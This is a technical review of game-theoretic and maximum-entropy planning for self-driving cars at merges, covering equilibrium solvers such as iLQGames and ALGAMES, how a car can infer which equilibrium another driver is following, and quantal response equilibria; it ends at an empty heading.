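# Maximum-entropy game-theoretic planning for autonomous vehicles under uncertainty about other drivers' intentions

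## The merging problem and the terms used to describe it

In game-theoretic planning, a self-driving car chooses its motion by taking into account that other drivers will partly respond to what it does. The standard example is a merge, where two cars approach one lane from two sides, roughly level with each other. Either car could go first, but they collide if both drivers press on, and both stop in front of an empty lane if both hang back. Cars could settle the order by radio, but *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications, found that researchers still test such cooperation mainly in simulation and on prepared data. For now, a self-driving car has to infer the other driver's intention from how the other car moves.

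The planners in this report, most of which date from 2021 to 2024, treat the other driver as noisily rational, which means the driver usually picks a good action and sometimes a poorer one. "Maximum entropy" refers to the mathematical method for modeling that noise. The *ego vehicle* is the car that does the planning (agent 1 in every formula). It assigns probabilities to the ways the merge could turn out and looks for an action that is acceptable in each case.

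### Why forecasting first can fail

Driving software usually runs in a fixed order. One module perceives the scene, another forecasts where the other cars will be over the next few seconds, and a planner then finds a path around them as if they were moving obstacles. Such software is a *reactive planner*, meaning that it responds to the current or predicted motion of other cars without modelling how they will respond to it. This omission matters little on an open road. At a merge, however, the other cars' motion depends on the ego vehicle's plan, which has not been made when the forecast is produced. For example, a driver in the target lane may drop back a few metres if the ego vehicle starts to move over, but hold speed if it doesn't.

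The best-known symptom is the *freezing robot problem*, a name from a 2010 paper by Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause on robots in crowds. The planner judges every way forward unsafe and the robot stops, although a way through exists. Vague forecasts can cause this, because if each person's predicted position spreads over several metres, the predictions soon cover the whole floor. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that even perfect forecasts would not help. If the robot treats everyone's exact future path as known and fixed, it must fit into whatever space is left, and its best route gets worse as the crowd grows. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, and a forecast that ignores the robot leaves out the room they would make for it. Similarly, when a car on a ramp needs to join a tight line of traffic, a perfect forecast of what the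 other drivers would do if nobody merged contains no gap for it to enter.

*ALGAMES* (2021), a paper on a solver for driving games, measured this in simulated attempts to join a crowded highway. When every car predicted that the others would continue straight at constant speed, the merging vehicle froze in 85 of 100 attempts. With a game-based planner, it merged in 96. The difference is partly due to the baseline's forecast, which was about the crudest available. No human drove any of the cars.

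A learned forecaster does not remove the problem. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) gave several planners the same neural traffic model and ran each 20 times on an on-ramp merge. The planner that forecast traffic before choosing its own plan took 11.5 seconds on average and still collided in two runs, while the team's proposed planner took 8.3 seconds and had no collisions. Three other planners, which let the forecast depend on the ego vehicle's own plan, had three to five collisions each because they overestimated how readily the other driver would give way. Twenty runs are too few to rank those three against one another, but Trautman had already warned that a robot becomes aggressive when its model assumes everyone will make way for it.

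Freezing can also come from symmetry. In a simulated test in *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024), two robot cars relied on a learned model that might at first predict that one would yield and the other would advance. Small deviations then made both cars hesitate, and the predictions for each car reinforced the other's hesitation until they deadlocked.

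*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) still traces both freezing and unsafe manoeuvres to the split between prediction and planning. How much the split matters depends on the traffic, though. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts that take the ego vehicle's plan into account with forecasts that do not. The plan-dependent forecasts raised the driving score by 4.4 points out of 100 in 30 simulated lane changes, but did not improve it on a broader set of difficult scenarios. The case for modelling interaction applies mainly to merges, lane changes and other situations where vehicles compete for space.

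### The merge as a dynamic game

So, Drews and colleagues (2022), in *MPOGames*, set the problem out in short time steps. The *state* $x_t$ is everything about the scene at step $t$ that bears on what happens next: here, the position, speed and heading of both cars. A *control* $u_t^i$ is what driver $i$ does at that step, such as accelerating or steering. The state then moves on according to the physics of the cars,

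$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t^1, u_t^2).$$

Each driver has a *cost*, a single number that adds up everything the driver would rather avoid. For the ego vehicle over $T$ steps it is

$$J^1 = \Phi^1(x_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} l^1(x_t, u_t^1, u_t^2).$$

The running cost $l^1$ penalises straying from the lane centre, missing the target speed or coming too close to the other car, and $\Phi^1$ penalises a bad final position. $J^1$ depends on both drivers' controls, but the ego vehicle chooses only its own. The merge is therefore a *dynamic game*, in which several agents act over time, share one evolving state, and each minimise their own cost.

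In such a game "the best action" usually has no meaning until one says what the other driver does. A strategy that is best whatever the others do, a dominant strategy, is rare in realistic traffic, as Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, note in their survey. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own. Write $U^1$ and $U^2$ for the two drivers' whole sequences of controls, and a star for the equilibrium choice. Then

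$$J^1(U^{1*}, U^{2*}) \le J^1(U^1, U^{2*}) \quad \text{for every } U^1,$$

and likewise for agent 2. "The ego vehicle goes first and the other driver slows down" can satisfy this. So can the reverse.

Planners generally cannot compute an equilibrium that holds against every possible change of strategy, so they look for a *local equilibrium*, where no *small* change helps. If the ego vehicle plans to go second, driving slightly faster only brings it closer to the other car's side, which raises its cost. Overtaking and going first might have a lower cost, but a search that moves in small steps will not reach that plan because the plans in between involve a collision. In a merging scenario, the *ALGAMES* solver started from 20 random guesses and converged to two solutions, one for each order of the cars. Each local equilibrium of this kind is called a *mode*, written $z$.

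The *value function* $V^1(x)$ is the ego vehicle's lowest expected cost from state $x$ onward, given how the other driver behaves. It is low when there is a gap alongside and plenty of ramp left, and high when the car is ten metres from the end of the ramp with no gap in sight. Each mode has its own value function, because the expected cost from the same position is lower if the other driver is about to let the car in. In *receding-horizon planning*, the car plans a few seconds ahead, executes the first step and plans again from its new state.

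In the Nash definition, both drivers decide at once. In its main rival, the Stackelberg or leader–follower game, one driver commits and the other responds. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions on six datasets of real traffic. It identified when each driver's speed began to depart from what the road alone would explain, and counted a merge as concurrent if all such changes fell within 0.4 seconds. Depending on the dataset, 44 to 59 percent of merges were concurrent and 34 to 48 percent sequential, and in the sequential ones the order of moves mostly stayed the same. Neither game therefore describes all merges. The paper cautions that the timing of visible behaviour does not reveal which equilibrium drivers follow, or whether they follow one.

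### What the ego vehicle cannot see

The ego vehicle does not know two things about other drivers, the first of which is their goals. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) treats interaction as a two-player game in which the human's reward depends on an internal state that the robot cannot observe. At a merge, this state might be how much of a hurry the other driver is in or how close a pass the driver will tolerate. In the notation above, the ego vehicle does not know $J^2$.

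The other unknown is which equilibrium the other driver will play. It remains even when the ego vehicle knows $J^2$ exactly, because both orders of merging are equilibria under the same costs. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, call this the strategy alignment problem. Their example is people and a robot crossing a room, where each pair must agree on which side to pass. It does not help much if one equilibrium is better for everyone, since a robot cannot count on the others to find it. Watching a driver for a week could reveal that driver's goals fairly well without showing who will go first in today's merge. In practice, a driver's goals and choice of equilibrium are related, because a driver in a hurry is more likely to play the "I go first" equilibrium.

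In another *ALGAMES* test, two simulated cars each solved the merge separately from deliberately different starting guesses. In a third of the samples, their first plans were incompatible, such as each planning to let the other through. As both cars kept replanning, the share of mismatches fell to 2 in 100. This is encouraging for cars running the same program, but it is weaker evidence about people, who do not recompute an equilibrium dozens of times a second.

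There are clues to go on. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), which put pairs of human drivers into one simulated merge, the cars' relative speed and the gap they were heading for predicted fairly well who would go first. A planner can store such evidence as a *belief* $b$, the probabilities it assigns to the modes, and revise it by *Bayes' rule* each time the other driver acts:

$$b_{t+1}(z) \propto P(u_t^2 \mid x_t, z)\, b_t(z).$$

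A mode gains probability to the extent that it made the observed action likely. The symbol $\propto$ means that one rescales the results to sum to 1.

The rule needs a probability for every action, which perfect rationality does not supply. A perfectly rational driver in a given mode would follow one exact trajectory, so even a slight unexpected touch of the brake would rule out every mode at once. This is one practical reason to assume *bounded rationality*, an idea that So and colleagues take from Herbert Simon. It means that people with limited time and attention settle for decisions that are good enough. In Duncan Luce's noisy version, drivers are less likely to choose actions that are worse for them, but every action remains possible. The maximum-entropy equilibrium builds this noise into the game itself.

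Some behavioural evidence supports the assumption, but some is hard to reconcile with it. Drivers in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* changed their acceleration only at a few key moments, which is not how someone who continuously minimises a cost would drive. *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (2021) reports an experiment in which drivers must work out who gives way on a road too narrow for two cars. Only a small share of participants played "Careful" or "Aggressive", the two strategies that could belong to a Nash equilibrium. Adding noise around an equilibrium can explain some of these deviations, but it explains less than it seems to if most people are not near any equilibrium.

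### A worked example

Suppose the ego vehicle can go, yield, or ease off, which means slowing a little so that either vehicle can still go first. The other driver either yields or goes.

Illustration: cost to the ego vehicle at a merge (invented numbers, lower is better)

| Ego vehicle's action | Other driver yields | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 10 |
| Yield | 3 | 1 |
| Ease off | 1.5 | 1.5 |

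In this example, the other driver faces the same costs for going and yielding, with the roles swapped. If the other driver yields, the ego vehicle does best to go, at a cost of 0. If the ego vehicle goes, the other driver does best to yield, at a cost of 1 instead of 10. Neither gains by switching alone, so "ego goes, other yields" is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is "ego yields, other goes". Both are *pure* equilibria, in which each driver picks one action for certain. Easing off appears in neither equilibrium because it is always the second-best response to a driver whose choice is known.

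Suppose the ego vehicle believes the other driver will yield with probability $p$. The expected cost is $10(1-p)$ for going, $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ for yielding, and 1.5 for easing off. At $p = 0.6$ these are 4, 2.2 and 1.5, so easing off is best, even though the other driver will probably yield and going would be best if they did. Easing off remains best for every $p$ between 0.25 and 0.85.

Planners differ in how they choose an action from this table. A reactive planner that forecasts the other car at constant speed predicts that it will go, and therefore yields, for an average cost of 2.2. If the other car runs the same software, both yield at a cost of 3 each, which is a small-scale example of freezing. A planner that commits to a single equilibrium ignores $p$, so its average cost is 4 if it has settled on going first. A *maximum-likelihood planner* uses the belief only to pick the most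 likely mode, which it then treats as certain. It goes, also at an average cost of 4, and would switch to yielding if $p$ fell below one half. *Hedging* means choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over all plausible modes, which here is easing off.

The hedging planner keeps some of its advantage even without a convenient middle option. It would yield up to $p = 0.75$ and go above that, so it would still disagree with the maximum-likelihood planner between 0.5 and 0.75. The advantage also depends on the penalties assigned to the outcomes. If the collision penalty is 100 instead of 10, going is the better choice only when $p$ exceeds 0.985, and a car that waits for that much certainty in dense traffic is close to freezing again.

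However, the ego vehicle's belief changes as it observes the other driver. Suppose drivers who mean to yield lift off the accelerator in three moments out of four, and drivers who mean to go do so in one out of four. Starting from 0.6, one lift raises $p$ to $0.6 \times 0.75 / (0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25)$, or about 0.82. Easing off is still the ego vehicle's best action. A second lift raises $p$ to 0.93, where going has an average cost of 0.69, and the ego vehicle should go. A path fixed in advance could not adapt to these observations. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) makes the same point about a junction. If the other driver may not stop, the only fixed plan that is sure to be safe is to wait outside the junction.

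A decision problem of this kind is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which one agent makes a sequence of decisions without seeing part of the state. The ego vehicle sees both cars but not the mode. Its plan has to specify an action for each belief it might come to hold, and a full solution also counts the information an action is likely to provide as part of its value. The table leaves this out, so if easing off gives the other driver time to show a preference, it is worth more than 1.5. Exact solutions are generally intractable, as So and colleagues point out, so a car that has to replan many times a second has to use an approximation.

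## Planners that commit to one equilibrium

The simplest approximation ignores the planner's belief about the other driver's intentions. The planner computes one equilibrium of the merge, predicts that the other driver will follow their part of it, and follows its own part. For years, even this was too slow to use on a moving vehicle. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier racing planner that solved a two-player game twice a second and another method that needed several minutes. The paper's own solver, which later papers call iLQGames, handled a scene with three agents in under a quarter of a second.

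### How iLQGames finds an equilibrium

If a game has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a single pass backwards through time is enough to compute an exact Nash equilibrium. Driving meets neither condition, because a car's sideways motion depends on the sine of its heading and a proximity penalty applies only at short range. iLQGames therefore replaces the real game with a linear-quadratic one that is accurate near a guessed trajectory, solves that game, and uses the solution to improve the guess.

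It starts from some strategy for each driver, which can be as crude as leaving all the controls at zero, and simulates both cars forward with their real dynamics. Call the resulting states $\hat x_t$ and controls $\hat u_t^i$, and let $\delta x_t$ and $\delta u_t^i$ be small departures from them. Near this trajectory the dynamics are approximately

$$\delta x_{t+1} \approx A_t\,\delta x_t + B_t^1\,\delta u_t^1 + B_t^2\,\delta u_t^2.$$

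The matrix $A_t$ describes how a small change in the present state carries over to the next one, and $B_t^i$ describes the effect of a small change in driver $i$'s control. The solver approximates each driver's running cost in the same spirit, with a slope $q_t^i$ and a curvature $Q_t^i$ for the state, and a slope $r_t^{ij}$ and a curvature $R_t^{ij}$ for each driver's control:

$$l^i \approx \text{const} + q_t^{i\top}\delta x_t + \tfrac12\,\delta x_t^\top Q_t^i\,\delta x_t + \sum_j \left(r_t^{ij\top}\delta u_t^j + \tfrac12\,\delta u_t^{j\top} R_t^{ij}\,\delta u_t^j\right).$$

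Now the solver works backwards. At the last step each driver's value function is the quadratic version of the final cost. At any earlier step $t$, suppose the solver already has driver $i$'s value function for step $t+1$, with curvature $S_{t+1}^i$ and slope $s_{t+1}^i$. Driver $i$ wants the control that minimises the cost now plus the value afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\left(R_t^{ii} + B_t^{i\top} S_{t+1}^i B_t^i\right)\delta u_t^i + B_t^{i\top} S_{t+1}^i\left(A_t\,\delta x_t + B_t^j\,\delta u_t^j\right) + B_t^{i\top} s_{t+1}^i + r_t^{ii} = 0,$$

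where $j$ is the other driver. Each driver's equation contains the other's control, so the solver has to treat the two as one linear system. Substituting the solution back gives the value functions for step $t$, and the recursion, which control theorists call the coupled Riccati equations, continues to the present moment.

The outcome is a new strategy for each driver:

$$u_t^i = \hat u_t^i - K_t^i\,\delta x_t - \eta\,k_t^i.$$

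The vector $k_t^i$ corrects the planned control, and the matrix $K_t^i$ determines how driver $i$ reacts if the cars deviate from their planned positions. The step size $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. Taking the full step often makes the procedure diverge because the approximation no longer holds at the new trajectory, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used a small fixed step such as 0.01. An ordinary optimiser could try several step sizes and keep the one that lowers the cost most, but in a game each of the two drivers has a separate cost, and a step that lowers one may raise the other.

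The solver then simulates forward with the new strategies and repeats the cycle until the trajectory stops changing. The result is an exact equilibrium of the last approximation. It usually resembles a local equilibrium of the real game but may not be one, because the approximation drops some of the coupling between one driver's cost and the other's controls. There is also no proof that the cycle converges from an arbitrary starting point.

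In practice the solver converged quickly. For a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, one cycle took less than 8 milliseconds on a 2017 laptop. The team also ran the solver on a small wheeled robot that had to cross a room while two people walked through it. The robot planned 10 seconds ahead and replanned every quarter of a second, and each solution took under 50 milliseconds because the solver started from the previous one. When one participant turned sharply right without warning, the robot stayed to the right of its earlier plan and then turned left to keep its distance. Replanning can evidently handle a surprise of that size. The team did not measure how often the computed equilibrium was the one the people were following.

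### Feedback, open-loop plans and influence

iLQGames returns *feedback* strategies, which are rules for what to do in whatever state the cars reach. An *open-loop* strategy is a fixed list of controls chosen from the starting state. The two lead to different equilibria because they treat the other driver's response differently. In an open-loop equilibrium, the ego vehicle's planner evaluates an early move towards the target lane as if the other driver's controls will stay exactly as planned. In a feedback equilibrium, the ego vehicle's value function includes the other driver's response to the state that the move creates. Frequent replanning only partly narrows this gap, because it lets an open-loop planner react to what the other driver has done, but it still computes each new plan as if the other driver will not react to it.

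*Iterative best response* searches for an open-loop equilibrium by optimising one vehicle's trajectory at a time. The planner optimises the ego vehicle's trajectory against a guess at the other car's, re-optimises the other car's trajectory against the result, and repeats until neither changes. Each step is an ordinary single-vehicle planning problem, so the method is easy to build and understand. However, it can need many steps, and convergence is guaranteed only under very restrictive conditions. In the tests reported in *ALGAMES*, it took 4 to 10 times as long as the ALGAMES solver to reach a typical accuracy.

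It also leaves something out. If the other driver would answer the ego vehicle's plan $U^1$ with the best response $U^{2*}$, the full effect of changing that plan is

$$\frac{dJ^1}{dU^1} = \frac{\partial J^1}{\partial U^1} + \frac{\partial J^1}{\partial U^2}\,\frac{\partial U^{2*}}{\partial U^1}.$$

Iterative best response keeps the first term and sets the second to zero. The second term is influence, the benefit to the ego vehicle when the other driver drops back because the ego vehicle has started to move over. The other car's trajectory adapts from one iteration to the next, but the ego vehicle never chooses a move to cause that adaptation.

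Ignoring the car's influence on other drivers can be a safer error than modeling it wrongly. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) tested the planner with and without an influence term in a simulated merge where the self-driving car began behind a human-driven one. With the term, the self-driving car cut in before it had passed the other car, and the two collided. The planner had assumed that the human could foresee its planned trajectory and would make room in advance.

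They split the problem by time scale. A lower-level planner plans the next half second in detail by iterative best response. An upper-level planner solves a five-second game on a simplified road, where the state is little more than the cars' relative position and speed and the self-driving car's position across the lanes. With so few variables, a computer can work backwards from the end of the game and store the long-run value of every cell in a grid, which has about 74,000 cells in one version. When the lower-level planner scores a plan, it adds the stored value of the state in which the plan ends. In the upper-level game, the self-driving car moves first at each step and the human responds. The human is noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

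In that merge, the lower level alone overtook the human but never changed lanes, while the two-level planner completed the manoeuvre. In an overtaking test, the two-level planner again succeeded and the lower level gave up, although the two-level planner reached almost 40 metres per second, about 5 above its target. A version with a richer upper level first closed in from behind to press the human to change lanes, then went around when that failed. Fisac and colleagues also gave the lower level a two-second horizon and three different starting guesses, but it still could not overtake. They concluded that the way the upper level models reactions matters more than its longer horizon. This is plausible, but two seconds is well short of the upper level's five, and a longer horizon for the lower level took too much computation to test.

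The upper level searches the whole grid, so its answer does not depend on a starting guess. Instead, the method settles who goes first by giving the self-driving car the first move at every step. It handles only two vehicles because the grid grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. In all these tests, another optimiser stood in for the human driver.

### Treating collisions as forbidden

iLQGames makes a near-collision expensive rather than impossible. If the penalty is too light, the cars come too close; if it is too heavy, the solver slows down or fails to settle. *ALGAMES*, whose first version appeared in October 2019, a month after iLQGames, imposes a minimum separation as a constraint $C \le 0$ instead. It adds two terms to each driver's cost, $\lambda C$ and $\tfrac12\rho C^2$, of which the second applies only when the constraint is violated or already carries a price. The solver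 looks for trajectories at which the gradients of all the drivers' extended costs are zero at once, using Newton's method. It then updates the price of a violation,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \rho C),$$

multiplies $\rho$ by ten and solves again. The price rises only where the cars are still too close, so no one has to find the right penalty in advance.

Mean time to solve one game, in milliseconds

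| Scene | Agents | ALGAMES | iLQGames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 | 104 |
| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 | 197 |
| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 | 705 |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 | 752 |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 | 362 |
| Intersection | 4 | 509 | 1,905 |

These are the *ALGAMES* team's own measurements. iLQGames did worst at the intersections with two and four agents, where it met the accuracy target only after the team multiplied its penalty by ten. The two solvers were similarly reliable. Over 1,000 slightly varied three-car merges, ALGAMES failed to converge five times and iLQGames three. When replanning continuously for three merging cars, ALGAMES updated its plan 69 times a second.

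With hard constraints, even after the order of the cars is settled, there is still a continuum of equilibria that differ in how much each car moves aside for the others. ALGAMES selects one by giving both cars in a pair the same multiplier $\lambda$ on their collision-avoidance constraint. The ALGAMES paper interprets this as a kind of fairness, but human drivers may not weight the constraint equally.

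### Why the starting guess decides who goes first

All of these solvers except the grid search improve an initial guess by small steps, so the guess determines which equilibrium they reach. Suppose the ego vehicle reaches the merge point half a second before the other car in the guessed trajectories. The proximity cost falls if the ego vehicle arrives a little earlier or the other car a little later, so each cycle widens the lead, and the solver ends at "ego goes first". If the guess has the ego vehicle half a second behind, each cycle widens the other car's lead instead, and the solver ends at "other car goes first". In both cases, the solver reaches its solution without comparing the two outcomes.

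Fridovich-Keil and colleagues showed the effect with three simulated people swapping places in a narrow hallway. They ran the solver from 500 random starting guesses, and nearly all the solutions fell into three groups, which differed in who made room for whom. In five cases the solver converged to other solutions, in which people passed within half a metre of each other although the intended separation was one metre.

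Solvers of this type are still in use. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) describes a traffic simulator built on one, and notes that the passing order depends on the starting guess and the cost parameters. A local equilibrium is enough for a simulator because the program moves every car, whereas a self-driving car controls only its own motion.

There are still good reasons to commit to one equilibrium. Solving for one takes tens of milliseconds, and following several multiplies the computation. Committing also keeps the car's behaviour steady. ALGAMES usually converges to the equilibrium nearest its previous plan, which keeps the car from switching between going first and going second each time it replans. Other drivers can more easily predict a car that sticks to its plan, and if they adapt to it, their behaviour will match the equilibrium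 it chose.

If one equilibrium passes a pedestrian on the left and another on the right, their average goes straight through the pedestrian. Peters and colleagues rejected planning for the average equilibrium because people would not normally follow such a path. This is a sound objection to averaging trajectories, but it does not apply to hedging, which averages costs.

Planners that commit to one equilibrium can conflict when two cars choose different ones. As described earlier, two cars running ALGAMES resolved most such conflicts by replanning. Steady plans help in other situations, but in the few conflicts that remained, each car's plan stayed nearly constant, so the disagreement persisted. The solver's designers advise estimating which equilibrium the other driver is following and switching to it.

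### Inferring the equilibrium that others follow

Peters and colleagues had already built a planner that commits to one equilibrium. It assumes that the people in a scene have agreed on an equilibrium through cues too subtle for a robot to read, and that the robot must work out which one and join it.

The method is a variant of the *particle filter*, which represents a belief by a set of weighted guesses. Before moving, the robot draws many random starting strategies, in this case S-shaped paths with varied turning and acceleration, and runs iLQGames from each. Every solution becomes a particle $k$ with weight $w^{(k)} = 1$. At each time step the robot re-solves the game for every particle, starting from that particle's last solution, and so obtains a prediction $\hat x_t^{(k)}$ of where everyone should now be. Then it compares the prediction with what it sees:

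$$w^{(k)} \leftarrow w^{(k)}\, p\!\left(x_t \mid \hat x_t^{(k)}\right).$$

Here $p$ is a bell curve around the prediction, which allows for people who do not follow an equilibrium exactly. The robot merges particles that have converged to the same trajectories, selects the particle with the largest weight, and applies its own part of that equilibrium. This makes it a maximum-likelihood planner.

The test scene was an open space in which each agent had to reach a goal on the far side. With two agents, the solver found two equilibria, one for each order of passing, and the agent that went first achieved a slightly better objective value. With three agents, it found eight. In two of them, all the agents circled the centre, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the other six were the possible orders of crossing. Listing such options by hand soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows.

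In 100 simulations with three agents, the filter predicted the middle of the trajectories, where the conflict occurs, much better than a baseline that assumed a random equilibrium. When the robot also acted on the inference, costs fell for the robot and the other two agents.

Planning time depended on the number of agents. With three, a solution took about 50 milliseconds to compute from scratch and just under 2 milliseconds to update. The 50 particles needed roughly 2.5 seconds to set up and a tenth of a second per update, the length of one time step. For five agents, the team used 150 particles and a faster solver from *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019), which reformulates the cars' motion to make it linear. A planning step still took 3.2 seconds on average, and 19.7 seconds when all 150 particles were in use. All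 of this ran on a single processor thread, although the particles could run in parallel.

The simulated people followed solutions of the same game the robot used, with the same costs and solver, so one of the robot's particles was likely to be nearly right. The filter cannot infer an equilibrium that its random starts never reached. Peters and colleagues left a study with human participants to future work. If the other driver in a merge is undecided and waiting to see what the ego vehicle does, there is also no choice yet for the filter to infer.

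The filter is also least informative at the start. All the weights begin equal, and the robot acts on the equilibrium with the largest weight, even if its lead is small. Later merge trials and a simulated race exposed this weakness. Peters and colleagues recognized the problem and considered QMDP, an approximation that evaluates each possible action against every equilibrium, assuming that the uncertainty will vanish after the next step. They found it hard to evaluate every control against every strategy the others might follow, but proposed trying QMDP first in future work.

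### Selecting an equilibrium by a stated objective

*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice of equilibrium explicit. The designer specifies a global objective, such as $wJ^1 + (1-w)J^2$, where the weight $w$ sets how much the first car's cost counts. The planner, Game-Theoretic Nested Search, then returns the equilibrium that minimises this objective.

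Each car has a precomputed graph of feasible one-second motions. An outer search extends joint plans for all the cars, trying the most promising first. For each candidate, an inner search checks whether any one car could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. If so, the planner discards the candidate and all its extensions. This is safe because the opening part of an equilibrium is itself an equilibrium, so a partial plan that fails the test cannot be extended into one. The test is narrower than the usual definition of equilibrium because it compares a car's plan only with alternatives that reach the same final state in the same number of steps.

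The search covers options that a small-step solver would miss. At a simulated crossroads, the first car went first whenever $w$ was at least one half, and the second car went first otherwise. On a three-lane merge, lowering the merging car's priority and raising the penalty for closeness changed that car's behavior from merging aggressively to yielding first, and finally to excessive caution. With two cars, solving took a few milliseconds at the crossroads and between 0.03 and 4.6 seconds on a two-lane road. With a third car, solving could take much longer, and one problem on a racetrack took 526 seconds. Building the graph for an overtaking scene took several hours, though a planner can reuse it.

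The cars select the same equilibrium if they all use a shared objective or an authority imposes one. Otherwise they may select different equilibria. Engle and colleagues simulated this case, and most of the cars that carried out mismatched plans collided. When every car instead replanned at each step, always choosing the equilibrium that was best for itself, the cars still collided in almost all scenarios. This seems to conflict with the ALGAMES result, where replanning removed most mismatches. The results probably differ because the ALGAMES cars disagreed only in their initial guess and then built on their latest plans, while these cars returned to their own preferred equilibrium at every step.

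Käfer, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, return to iterative best response with a stronger planner for each turn. Their method, IBR-GCS, represents the safe gaps between other cars in each lane at each moment as regions in a graph. A plan is a path from gap to gap, and the method chooses the gaps and speeds together, so a car can compare merging ahead with merging behind in one calculation. They assume that each car's cost depends only on its own motion and that cars affect one another only through safety rules. When one car lowers its cost, the sum of all the costs therefore falls by the same amount. That sum cannot fall forever, so taking turns must lead to an equilibrium, or near one if the individual solutions are slightly inexact.

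In a simulated merge with six vehicles, IBR-GCS converged after two rounds, taking 297 seconds to compute nine seconds of driving. It can still reach different equilibria depending on the starting trajectories and which vehicle updates first, so an arbitrary feature of the program may determine who yields.

Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory*, tested their planner on a real electric shuttle bus in a merge. At each step, the planner considers a few possible headings for every road user and checks each cell of the resulting cost table for an equilibrium. A separate rule sets the bus's speed, assuming that the other road users keep their current speeds. The bus slows down if it would be just short of the conflict point when the nearest road user arrives, and speeds up if it would be just past it. Who goes first therefore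 depends mostly on who would arrive first at current speeds, so the method settles priority more like a reactive planner than a game-theoretic one.

None of these rules reveals what a particular human driver has chosen. The starting guess, update order and designer's weights are part of the ego vehicle's software, and only the particle filter uses the other driver's behaviour. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) still describes equilibrium selection as a long-standing problem. Its setting comes from recent news reports of deadlocked self-driving cars, but its solution assumes that each vehicle knows the other's goal. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls for tests of whether game-based agents select equilibria in realistic patterns. It also notes that distracted, confused or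 rule-breaking drivers may not fit any model of rational play, even one that allows for limited rationality.

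## The maximum-entropy equilibrium of Mehr and colleagues

The particle filter of Peters and colleagues allows for human error only when the robot compares a prediction with what it sees. The players in the game that produces the prediction are still perfectly rational. In *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021) included the error in the game itself, so that drivers act noisily and expect one another to do the same. They called the result the *entropic cost equilibrium*, and later papers also call it the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Mehr, Wang and colleagues published a journal version with further tests under the same title in 2023. Their approach combines a noisy equilibrium from economics with a method for learning what taxi drivers care about when they choose a route.

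### Equilibrium among people who make mistakes

In laboratory games, people often depart from Nash equilibrium. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing sum or to pass it on. Reasoning backwards from the last turn implies that the first player should take at once, yet fewer than one in ten do, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, report. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a model in which players choose better actions more often, but not always, and know this about each other. In its most common form, the logit, a player whose action $a$ has expected cost $C(a)$ chooses it with probability

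$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-C(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-C(a')/\alpha}}.$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise. Each player's expected costs depend on the other's probabilities, so a *quantal response equilibrium* is a pair of probability distributions, each a noisy response to the other.

In the earlier merge example, without the option of easing off, one equilibrium at $\alpha = 1$ has the ego vehicle going about 95 percent of the time and the other driver yielding more than 99.9 percent of the time. The ego vehicle errs more often because its error leads to a smaller loss. It loses 3 instead of 0 if it yields to a driver who is also yielding, whereas a driver who goes when the ego vehicle goes loses 10 instead of 1. Swapping the roles gives another equilibrium. At $\alpha = 10$, the greater noise has eliminated both, and in the only remaining equilibrium each driver yields about 56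 percent of the time.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many actions, and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero. Their follow-up, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), extended the idea to games with several moves.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that the most general version of quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game, so no such behaviour could prove it wrong. Goeree and colleagues reply that this requires errors that systematically favour some actions over others. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every action, as the logit formula assumes, data can contradict the theory. This reply is weaker for driving, where researchers usually have to estimate the drivers' costs as well. Doubling both the temperature and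 every cost leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a flexible enough cost function can account for many patterns that the noise alone could not.

### Learning costs from taxi routes

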